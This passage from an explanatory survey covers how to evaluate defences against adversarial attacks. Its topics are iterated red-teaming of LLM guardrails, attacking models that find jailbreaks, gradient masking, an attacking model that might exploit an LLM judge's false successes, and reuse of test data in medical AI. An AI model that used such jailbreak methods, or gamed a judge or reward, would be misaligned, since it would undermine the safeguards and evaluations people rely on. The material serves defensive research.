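The guardrail also improved against new attacks. The share of harmful requests for which the attacker failed rose from 0% to 45%. When the attacker succeeded, it needed an average of 11.09 attempts in the last round, up from 1.50 at the start. The 45% is the most informative result in the experiment because the attacker was working against the same guardrail that the researchers were scoring. But that was the guardrail from the third round. The researchers updated the rules once more after the last attack and did not test the final version against an attacker that could adapt to it.

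The third-round guardrail was also tested on ready-made prompts from four public collections, with a success rate of 99% on JailbreakBench and 100% on AdvBench. The initial guardrail had already reached 96% on JailbreakBench, which left little room for improvement. An attacker who could keep trying still got past the third-round guardrail on 55% of requests, so the near-perfect scores on fixed prompts are much less reassuring.

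Every added rule can also block harmless requests. If each rule wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions, and the errors are independent, ten rules block 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. Retraining a model to refuse more can have a similar effect, as it apparently did with Phi-3. Clinical models are especially prone to this problem because legitimate questions can look dangerous, such as when a toxicologist asks what dose of a drug is lethal.

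Huang and colleagues tried to control false alarms by generating three harmless prompts for every harmful one and checking each new guardrail on them. They report a false positive rate near zero. The rate could be higher on questions from real users, because a language model wrote the harmless prompts and the pipeline used them to validate the guardrails.

### From the changed model to the attackers

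Access to the changed model keeps the attacks up to date and can also push the attackers to look for new weaknesses. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) observed in *Active Attacks* that a language model trained to attack a fixed target tends to settle on a few easy attacks. One such attacker kept producing variations on the same privacy violation.

To solve this, they periodically retrained the target to refuse the prompts found so far, so that those prompts earned little reward. They also reset the attacking model to its original state, so that it wouldn't keep producing the same kinds of prompts, and restarted the search. The variety of prompts grew for about five rounds before levelling off. They trained the final defended model on the prompts from every round, which should also reduce forgetting.

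Yun and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one, GFlowNet, which was designed to find varied attacks but kept the target fixed. For each method, they trained a model to refuse its prompts, then attacked that model with the other method's prompts. The newer method's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on GFlowNet's prompts, while GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the other model. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, which is generous because the two rates are for different attacks on different models. The difference is still large, and the repeated retraining added only about 6% to the training time.

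Across four target models, the defended versions withstood an average of 99.71% of prompts from the various attack methods, compared with 91.00% for models trained on GFlowNet's prompts. These are good results, but the attacking models had finished training before the final defence was in place, so they don't measure resistance to someone who sets out to break that defence. The defended version of one small model also kept its scores on six general tests, but none of those tests checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

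### Gradient masking

Giving the attackers the changed model can backfire if the model affects how well their attack works. Adversarial training with FGSM is the clearest example. FGSM looks only at the gradient at the original image and treats the loss around that image as a straight slope:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$$

FGSM would find the worst permitted change in one step if the loss were a straight slope. But if the loss curves sharply near the original image, the gradient there can point in the wrong direction, and FGSM then makes a harmless change.

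Developers who train on FGSM images are trying to minimise this quantity:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The parameters θ appear both in the model that classifies the altered image and in the gradient that determines the alteration. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by teaching the model to classify dangerous images correctly or by changing the shape of the model's loss so that FGSM no longer finds those images, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

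In an invented example, an attacker may only brighten or darken a whole X-ray by up to four levels. The classifier's loss on the original image is 0.5. Darkening the image by four levels lowers the loss to 0.2, and the classifier is right. Brightening it by four levels raises the loss to 3.0, and the classifier misses the pneumonia. At first, the loss rises steadily with brightness, so FGSM brightens the image and finds the error.

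Training then creates a small dip in the loss for images slightly brighter than the original, so the loss at the original image now rises towards darker images. FGSM therefore darkens the X-ray by four levels, the classifier gets it right, and the measured robustness goes up. But the classifier still misses the pneumonia when the image is four levels brighter. PGD can find that error by starting from a random point, such as two levels brighter, where the loss still rises towards the failure.

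This is called gradient masking, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) identified it in single-step adversarial training. The paper found that the trained models had learned to make the attacks generated against them weak, instead of learning to resist strong ones. The models remained vulnerable to images altered to fool an undefended model, because that model's gradients were still informative. They were also vulnerable to a version of FGSM that first takes a small random step, which moves it out of the area around the original image where the gradients are distorted.

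The proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds training images altered to fool other, fixed models. The model being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient. For the imaginary X-ray classifier, the developers could alter some training images using the gradients of several older classifiers.

Another sign of masking is that transferred images cause more errors than a white-box attack does. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the white-box attack is probably failing to search properly.

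### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also set in abruptly. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described how a network's accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to zero during FGSM training, even though the network still does well on FGSM images. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Developers who track only FGSM accuracy would not notice anything wrong.

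On small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255, a network trained with ordinary FGSM correctly classified about 85% of clean images and 0% of images attacked with PGD. When Wong and colleagues started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget, accuracy under PGD rose to about 44%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. This was close to the result of training with PGD and took a small fraction of the computation. The random start makes the attack sample the gradient at different points around each image, so distorting the gradient at one point is no longer enough to defeat the attack.

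Even with the random start, accuracy under PGD collapsed to zero again when the FGSM step was too long. Wong and colleagues therefore recommended running PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stopping when accuracy drops. In a full pipeline, a similar check belongs in step 5, because a collapsed model could pass as the best candidate so far if the attackers used only FGSM.

### From the judge to both sides

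The judge's verdicts on a clinical language model's answers show the attackers which approaches to develop further and the developers which failures to repair. If the judge misses a harmful answer, neither side learns about it. If it marks a safe answer as harmful, the attackers pursue a false lead, and the developers may train the model to refuse a reasonable question.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, looked for false successes in a bank's system for testing the guardrails of financial-services models. An attacking model wrote 12 attacks for each goal, and the language model Opus 4.8 judged most of the free-text results. The attack's reward, r<sub>i</sub>, was higher when the target complied less with its policy. Training then compared each reward with the others for the same goal:

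$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

μ is the average reward for that goal, σ is the standard deviation, and A<sub>i</sub> determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attack. Suppose 11 attacks fail and get a reward of 0.1 each, while the judge mistakenly gives the twelfth 0.9. The twelfth attack gets an A<sub>i</sub> of a little over 2 and each of the others gets about −0.2, so the judge's one error has by far the strongest influence on what the attacking model learns about that goal.

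To find such errors, Liu and colleagues selected 274 attacks that the judge had marked as successful but whose explanations suggested it had counted the wrong fault. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved its goal. A comparable mistake in a clinical test would be to mark an attack seeking a dangerous dose as successful when the model had given no dose but had revealed a patient's address. Revealing the address is a real failure, but correcting the model's dosing advice would not fix it.

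Liu and colleagues chose the 274 cases because they looked suspicious, so the cases don't give an error rate. The reward formula makes it plausible that the attacking model learned to exploit the judge, but this experiment did not demonstrate it. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that an error by the judge isn't necessarily evidence of such learning.

To test a detector of personal data, the attacker must hide a particular piece of data, such as a phone number, in its text. It could take a shortcut by leaving the number out or changing a digit. The detector might then find nothing, and the attack would look successful. The system therefore checks that the number is present before rewarding the attacker for getting past the detector.

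Replacing the judge is harder, because a new judge can repeat the old one's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model on Opus 4.8's verdicts, its agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% to 92.3%, so it learned to imitate Opus, possibly including its false successes. Another model, Jev, correctly rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. But it also did not confirm about a third of all the successes Opus had recorded, and without a human review nobody knows how many of those were genuine.

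Yun and colleagues' experiment had a related weakness, because the same classifier was used to reward the attacking model and to score whether the final model had withstood each attack. If that classifier consistently misses one kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the final score doesn't count it. Yun and colleagues also trained attackers with a different classifier and still found varied, effective attacks, which is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on the quirks of one classifier.

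### From scores to the next defence

Scores help people abandon defences that don't work and aim the next round at the remaining weaknesses. They are also the easiest feedback to misuse, because a score can rise without the model becoming more robust. If developers keep whichever candidate scores highest under attack, they will favour gradient masking and label leakage as readily as a real repair.

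In the mammography experiment, this rule would have chosen the classifier with an AUC of 99.9% on attacked images, which was the worst of the three on real ones. A limit on how much performance a classifier could lose on clean images would have ruled it out, but would not have ruled out the collapsed network in the experiment by Wong and colleagues, which still classified about 85% of ordinary photographs correctly. The developers would have needed to test that network with an attack other than FGSM to reject it.

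## Overfitting to known attacks: definition and argument

The collapsed network looked robust because its test used only FGSM. Testing with a stronger attack, or with ten attacks, makes this mistake less likely but cannot rule it out. A threat model usually allows far more attacks than anyone can run, so a defence can stop every attack its developers have tried and still fail against others.

### The overestimate

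Let T be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Let K be the known attack set, which contains the attacks the developers have used while building or choosing the defence. On a test of n images, the robust accuracy against any set of attacks S is

$$R_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in S}\, c(a, x_i)$$

Here c(a, x<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if the model gets image x<sub>i</sub> right under attack a, and 0 if it gets the image wrong. The minimum drops to 0 as soon as one attack works, so an image counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack in S. Leaving the image unaltered counts as an attack too, so that ordinary errors are included. The overestimate is

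$$O = R_K - R_T$$

O cannot be negative, because every attack in K is also in T. If an attack in K makes the model fail on an image, the image counts as wrong against T as well, so R<sub>K</sub> is at least as high as R<sub>T</sub>.

A fixed set of attacks thus gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Adding an attack can lower the bound or leave it unchanged, but developers cannot tell how far the bound still is from the true accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that the true accuracy is often computable in theory but usually intractable to compute in practice.

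The proof assumes that both scores come from the same images and that every known attack stays within the threat model. If the scores came from different patients, chance could reverse their order. The same definition works for the clinical language model, with questions in place of images and the judge's verdict in place of the label.

Overfitting is only part of the overestimate, because a weak attack gives too high a score even on an undefended model. Overfitting to known attacks is the part that the defence adds, which is the gain in R<sub>K</sub> minus the gain in R<sub>T</sub>.

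### Ten images and four attacks

In an invented example, a classifier gets ten unaltered X-rays right. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 and 2, attack B images 3 and 4, and attack C images 5 and 6. The classifier still gets eight images (80%) right under each attack alone, but only four (40%) right under all three.

The lowest accuracy under any single attack is twice as high as the combined figure, because it ignores the attacker's freedom to switch attacks between images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also recommend counting image by image. The result can never be higher than the lowest of the per-attack averages:

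$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in K} c(a,x_i)\;\le\;\min_{a\in K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a,x_i)$$

In practice, the difference is often smaller than in this example. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network on handwritten digits to resist both small pixel changes and small rotations combined with shifts. Its accuracy was 89.6% under pixel changes, 85.6% under rotations and shifts, and 83.8% when the attacker could choose between the two for each image. Averaging over the attacks can be much more misleading. Another of their networks, trained only against pixel changes, averaged 45.8% across the two attacks but only 0.2% when the attacker could choose between them.

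Suppose the developers of the X-ray classifier build a defence that stops A, B and C. The classifier now scores 100% against the known attack set. Then someone designs attack D, which fools the defended classifier on seven images (1 to 5, 7 and 8). The true robust accuracy is at most 30%, and could be lower if a fifth attack fools the classifier on any of the remaining three images. The 100% score is therefore an overestimate of at least 70 points.

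The defence may still have helped. Suppose the threat model allows only these four attacks, and D would have fooled the original classifier on the same seven images. C also fooled the original classifier on image 6, so that classifier's true robust accuracy would have been 20%.

| Classifier | Against A, B and C | Against all four attacks | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
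| Defended | 100% | 30% | 70 points |

The developers measured a gain of 60 points, but the real gain was 10. The other 50 points are overfitting to the known attacks.

### New patients and new attacks

Developers of ordinary classifiers guard against overfitting by testing on new patients. Developers of defended classifiers also need to test on new attacks. In the table below, "seen" patients are those whose data the developers used for training or tuning, and "seen" attacks are those in the known attack set.

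| | Seen attacks | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen patients** | How well the model fits the patients and attacks it learned from | Whether the defence works against new attacks on familiar patients |
| **Unseen patients** | Whether the defence works on new patients against familiar attacks | Whether the defence works when both are new, as they would be in a hospital |

Developers who train with PGD and then run PGD on the test patients have measured only the bottom-left cell. Testing on a million more patients would make that number more precise but would provide no information about unseen attacks. Developers can find out how much the choice of attack matters by comparing the two cells within one row, where the patients are the same. The bottom-right cell is the most realistic of the four, but it is still an upper bound because it covers only the new attacks that someone has tried.

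An attack can also be partly unseen, as when a familiar attack runs for longer than it did in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for small colour photographs against seven steps of PGD. It classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the same seven steps and 45.8% under 20 steps.

### Problems that look similar

Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which a model's defence works less well on new patients than on those it was trained on, even against the same attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks against PGD and tested them with the same attack on new images. On small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% partway through training and dropped to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. On a larger collection of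 photographs with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy dropped from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

In the table, this is a gap between the two cells in the left-hand column. Developers can detect it by testing on new patients and largely prevent it by stopping training early. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training with early stopping matched the gains claimed for a more elaborate method. But early stopping does not protect against overfitting to PGD itself, because developers decide when to stop based on a score that also comes from PGD.

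A defence can overfit to a method of attack even if every test item is new. This differs from benchmark contamination, in which test items get into the training data and a model can answer them from memory. For example, a clinical language model trained on a public list of hostile prompts might refuse those exact prompts but comply with reworded ones. Removing the leaked items would solve the contamination problem.

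Gradient masking is one cause of the overestimate, but not the only one. A classifier with informative gradients can still have lost the errors that attacks A, B and C exploit while keeping those that D exploits.

### The argument and its premises

The upper bound shows that a score against known attacks can be too high. The case for distrusting such a score after several rounds of repair needs more steps:

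1. A claim of robustness covers every attack the threat model allows.
2. The known attack set contains only some of those attacks.
3. Developers keep defences because they score well against the known attack set.
4. Some defences score well against that set without stopping other attacks.
5. Therefore, a high score against the known attack set stops being evidence about the other attacks.

Developers can avoid the argument by limiting their claim to one attack, such as "This classifier withstands 20 steps of PGD", which a test can settle. But that claim is of little use to a hospital, because an attacker can take more than 20 steps. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing time, arguing that a model is no more robust if a successful attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

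The known attack set is nearly always a tiny part of what the threat model allows. With a budget of 4/255, each pixel in an 8-bit X-ray can take up to nine values, so a 224 by 224 image has up to 9<sup>50,176</sup> permitted versions, a number with nearly 48,000 digits. But some threat models are small enough to search completely. Tramèr and Boneh tested small rotations and shifts by trying all those on a grid. If the threat model allows only those changes, the overestimate on the tested images is zero.

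Any pipeline that accepts a change only when robust performance rises is selecting by score. Adversarial training does this too, since each update favours parameters that lower the loss on the current attacks. Developers could avoid such selection by finalising the defence before seeing any attack results and reporting the first score. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final measurement on test data. If the developers then change the defence, they need an attack designed for the new version.

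There is strong evidence that some defences work only against the attacks their developers used. One example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the digits jump between 0 and 1, PGD has no gradient to follow, so the defence's developers wrote a special attack for the encoding. After training against that attack, their network was 80% accurate under it on small colour photographs. Athalye and colleagues calculated a gradient using a smooth approximation of the jumps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30% with the same perturbation budget, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

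Other defences have failed too. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on designs that obscured the gradient. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the threat models the developers had set. The other two held up, including the adversarial training proposed by Mądry and colleagues. Narrow defences are therefore common enough to worry about, although a high score does not show that a defence is narrow.

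A score is evidence as long as robust models are more likely to achieve it than fragile ones, so it is a little too strong to say that the score "stops being evidence". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of candidate defences are robust and that 90% of those pass a PGD test. If the developers have never used PGD, perhaps only 5% of fragile candidates pass, and a pass raises the probability that a candidate is robust from 20% to 82%. If they have tuned every candidate against PGD, perhaps 60% of fragile candidates pass, and a pass raises the probability only to 27%.

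### Whether PGD can stand in for other attacks

The argument would be much weaker if one known attack were so strong that no other did much better. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that PGD is such an attack among those that use only gradients. They make a comparison with cryptography, which requires only that a system resist attackers with limited computing power. They argue that resisting all gradient-only attacks would be a broad form of security, because most optimisation in machine learning uses gradient methods.

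Their tests support the conjecture. Their network for handwritten digits classified 89.3% of images correctly under the longest PGD run, with 100 steps from each of 20 starts, and at least 92.7% under every other kind of attack they tried. This comparison favours PGD, because the other attacks on the network itself used at most 40 steps and one start. But when PGD also used 40 steps and one start, the network's accuracy was 93.2%, so none of the other attacks did much better than PGD.

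The conjecture has held up less well on other people's defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the combination that Mouton and colleagues later used on medical images. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of which had relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. A version of AutoAttack that needed slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case. For 13 models, the reduction was more than 10%.

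Croce and Hein also compared PGD with an improved gradient attack on 43 networks, giving both the same number of steps. Among the standard versions of PGD, the one that was most often the strongest left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The improved attack, which adjusts its own step size and uses a different loss, left 48.53%. Both attacks use only gradients, so the gap of 6.3 points is direct evidence against the conjecture as a general rule.

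Most of the improvement came from the new loss. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the correct class's score is 5 higher than the other's, 1 − p is about 0.007. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change any decision, but it reduces 1 − p to about 7 × 10<sup>−218</sup>. In standard 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Two classifiers that make identical decisions on every image can therefore get very different results under PGD.

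Croce and Hein found this problem in a published network, where almost every entry in the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant let PGD find many more errors.

PGD can be an excellent test of one network and a poor test of another. This matters for repeated testing because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, an attack that was the strongest available when the developers started probably no longer is once they have tuned a defence against it.

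Adversarial training with strong gradient attacks can also overfit a model to those attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit network against three types of gradient attack, and it appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was only about 50% under attacks that don't use gradients.

### Attacks of other types

Even a perfect version of PGD would cover only attacks within the pixel budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute a claim about that threat model, although it may show that the defence has limited practical use. Experiments with other types of attack are therefore evidence of how a defence performs when the claim made for it, or the hospital's need, goes beyond the attacks used in training.

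Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on small colour photographs with pixel changes of up to 4/255. It was right on 71.0% of images under such changes. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between these changes and an attack that limits the total change across the image, which allows large changes to a few pixels. Accuracy was 8.7% when the second option was instead to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

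Training against both pixel changes and rotations raised accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7%. Tramèr and Boneh then combined a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change in the same image, which the network had not trained on, and accuracy fell to 56.0%.

They also prove that resistance to one type of attack can rule out resistance to another. Their simplified data have one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands tiny changes to every feature, but an attacker can defeat it by changing that feature a lot. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands a large change to one feature but fails when every feature changes slightly. For suitable limits on the size of each attack's changes, every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better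 than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are more complicated, but the proof shows that R<sub>K</sub> can rise while R<sub>T</sub> falls.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, looked for this trade-off in photographs of 100 kinds of object. They built a benchmark of six attacks that developers are not supposed to use in training, including warping, artificial fog and changes to compressed image data. In the scores below, 100 means that a network does as well as networks trained specifically against that attack, not that it is 100% accurate.

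| Largest pixel change in training, out of 255 | Accuracy on clean images | Score against pixel changes | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with small pixel changes also helped against attacks that were not used in training, so some robustness carries over. But as the budget rose from 4 to 32, the score against the known attack rose by 16 points while the score against the unforeseen attacks fell by 10.5. A developer who tested only with pixel changes would have chosen a network worse against the other six attacks.

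Adding more known attacks did not solve the problem. A model trained on changes limited in overall size, rather than per pixel, scored 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks. Training on both kinds of change took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. The size of these effects may not carry over to X-rays, for which artificial fog isn't a realistic attack. Some of the distortions are also large enough to see.

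More recent work finds a similar pattern among attackers who can see only a model's decisions. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. An attack called OARS got past it by using its rejections as feedback. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a defence that withstood OARS, but they report that attacks which keep adjusting to a defence's responses eventually get past defences of this type. They argue that a defence is trustworthy only if someone has tested it against an optimal attacker. Almost no experiment could meet that standard if it is taken literally, because testers can rarely know that no better attack exists.

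## Reusing the same test patients in every round

A tester who ran every attack in the threat model could still overestimate robust accuracy by reusing the same test patients. The pipeline described earlier saves these patients for one final measurement, but patients with reliable diagnoses are scarce, and developers whose model fails will want to repair it and test it on the same patients again. Once they use those results to choose a defence, the test patients have become tuning data, and the chosen defence's score is partly due to luck.

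### The best of twenty equal defences

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduces the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans. If scientists test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, one colour will eventually show a statistically significant link by chance. Similarly, when developers test many defences, one can appear to work by chance.

Suppose the developers of the X-ray classifier try twenty defences. Each has a true robust accuracy of 70%, which here means its accuracy under one fixed attack over all the patients the hospital might see. The developers score every defence on 400 test patients. With true accuracy p and n patients, the standard error of one score is

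$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}} \approx 2.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the developers can expect the winner to score about 74.3%, or about 78.6% with 100 patients. The winner is no better than the other nineteen, and its expected score on new patients is still 70%. A hospital that saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the defence had stopped working.

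Luck can also hide a better defence. If one of the twenty defences had a true robust accuracy of 72%, it would get the highest score only about one time in ten with 100 test patients, and one time in five with 400.

These figures assume independent scores, but every defence faces the same patients. An X-ray that defeats one defence will often defeat the others, so the scores rise and fall together and the winner stands out less. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ (rho), the winner's expected advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75, an invented value, would halve it:

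| Test patients | Standard error | Expected best of 20, independent scores | Expected best of 20, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 78.6% | 74.3% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 70.9% | 70.4% |

The first column has to count patients, not images. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) warns that images from the same patient are correlated. Four X-rays from each of 100 patients therefore usually give a less precise score than one X-ray from each of 400.

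### When each score shapes the next defence

The developers in the example listed all twenty defences before they saw any scores, but developers using a pipeline see one score and then decide what to try next. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn make a similar distinction between selection-based and adaptive overfitting in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. Adaptive choices are harder to correct for, because nobody knows in advance which candidates the developers will test.

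In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases (cases kept out of training), each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could average more than 50% accuracy on new cases.

Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if it correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. The analyst then added up the 500 variables with the strongest training correlations, weighting them equally. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout cases.

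This score comes from chance correlations. A variable that passes the check has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. The sum of 500 such variables leans towards the correct label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so it points to the correct label about 63% of the time.

A developer could do something similar with defences. They could try a new noise level, keep it because robust accuracy rises by half a point, then adjust the filter and check again. These seemingly minor choices can together fit the defence to the test patients.

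### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution is a reusable holdout. The developers can do what they like with the training data, but they cannot see the holdout data. They submit each candidate to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which has a threshold T and a budget B. It works as follows:

1. Thresholdout calculates the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It checks whether the two scores differ by more than T plus some random noise.
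3. If they don't, it returns the training score. The developers learn only that the holdout score is close.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one. It also draws part of the threshold's noise afresh.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, suppose T is 4 points, the budget is 10 and the noise in the threshold is negligible. If a candidate has a robust accuracy of 72% on the training patients and 70% on the holdout patients, Thresholdout returns 72%. If a second candidate scores 79% and 71%, Thresholdout might return 71.8%, and the budget falls to 9.

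The method borrows from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics so that no single person's data has much effect on the answer. Releasing test results this way makes it hard for developers to fit a model to the quirks of the particular test patients.

When Dwork and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to about 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever it is close enough to the holdout score. That error is too large for an acceptance rule like the one in the earlier example, which allowed a loss of only 3 points.

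Comparing holdout scores with training scores is also awkward for adversarially trained models. They can do much better on attacked training images than on new ones, so nearly every candidate could use up some of the budget. The guarantee still holds if the training score is replaced with a score from another source, so the developers could use a separate group of tuning patients.

Thresholdout's mathematical guarantee requires a very large holdout set. For 20 candidates, a budget of 5, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 23 million patients, although this number grows only slowly as candidates are added. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiments. A hospital with 400 test patients could still use Thresholdout as a sensible precaution, but the guarantee would not apply.

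### Adapting the method to medical tests

Thresholdout was designed for averages, such as the share of patients a model gets right. Many medical studies instead report the AUC, which compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, extended some of its guarantees to the AUC and simulated developers repeatedly updating a model and reusing the same test set. The models overfitted even when the developers saw only one overall score for each model. Thresholdout substantially reduced this overfitting but made the scores slightly less certain.

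Gossmann, Pezeshk, Wang and Sahiner developed the method further in 2021. DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC*, the code published by an imaging research division of the FDA, describes three versions of the simulation:

- With naive reuse, the developers choose the model with the highest test AUC in every round.
- With Thresholdout, they choose using the AUC that the algorithm returns.
- An "oracle" knows from the start which few variables predict the outcome, so it has nothing to select. Its performance shows the best result that each type of classifier could achieve.

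Each run trained five types of classifier over 30 rounds with one fixed test set, and the researchers repeated the naive simulation 100 times. They also tested the method on real head CT scans, where the task was to detect bleeding inside the skull. As in 2018, Thresholdout substantially reduced overfitting but made the reported scores slightly less certain. These experiments measured ordinary performance, so they don't show how well the method works when the score is robust accuracy.

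### A tree of possible updates

Developers can reveal even less about the test patients by reporting only whether a candidate passed. If the answers so far fit in k bits, the developers could have received at most 2<sup>k</sup> different sets of answers. Dwork and colleagues used this to prove that the chance of a misleading result grows by at most a factor of 2<sup>k</sup>.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to updates of medical models. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA, which also funded the project. Each update undergoes a hypothesis test that assumes the update is unacceptable, and the testers approve it only if the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption.

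"Acceptable" can mean better than the original model or better than the last approved one. This choice affects whether performance can gradually decline. The definition can also combine several conditions, as the pipeline's acceptance rule does.

The developers' possible choices form a tree. They propose one update first, and their second proposal may depend on whether the testers approved it. That gives two possible second updates, four possible third updates and so on. For T tests, the tree contains 2<sup>T</sup> − 1 possible updates, which is 7 for three tests and 32,767 for fifteen. The developers follow only one path, but the statistical correction has to cover the updates they would have proposed if the testers had decided differently.

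The goal is to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of approving even one unacceptable update. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate equally among all the updates in the tree. With a permitted error rate of 10% and fifteen tests, each update gets about 0.0003%. To pass, an update must beat the required performance by about 4.5 standard errors, compared with 1.3 for a single test, and few real improvements are that large.

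Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost statistical power (the ability to recognise good updates) by recycling the error allowance. With two tests, the tree contains three possible updates, each with a starting allowance of 3.3%. If the testers approve the first update, they can pass on 80% of its allowance, which raises the next update's allowance to 6%. This is safe because the family-wise error rate counts only whether any mistake occurs. A correct first approval uses up none of the permitted error, and if the first approval was wrong, further mistakes can't raise the rate.

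They also developed two methods that account for the similarity between updates. One uses the correlation between updates within a run of rejections. For the other, the developers write down a hypothetical series of updates in advance. The testers never approve these planned updates or reveal their scores, but the more closely the real updates resemble the planned ones, the easier it is to approve good real updates.

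### What protection costs

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tried to overfit. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was unacceptable. The developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases and pushed further in the same direction whenever one was approved.

When the testers allowed a 10% error rate for each change separately, they approved at least one worse model in 75% of simulations. By the end, they concluded that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Limiting the developer's feedback to yes-or-no answers was not enough to prevent these errors without a correction for repeated testing. All the corrected methods kept the chance of a wrong approval to about 10%.

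In a second simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing dataset, and most updates were real improvements. The test set had 800 cases, and the developer could submit up to 15 updates. On average, 2 updates passed with the Bonferroni correction, 4.5 with recycling alone, and 5 and 5.5 with the two methods that also used similarity. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction, so a test that is too strict could leave patients with a worse model.

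The team also tried the methods on intensive-care records, updating a model that predicted episodes of low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They used 500 admissions for testing. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

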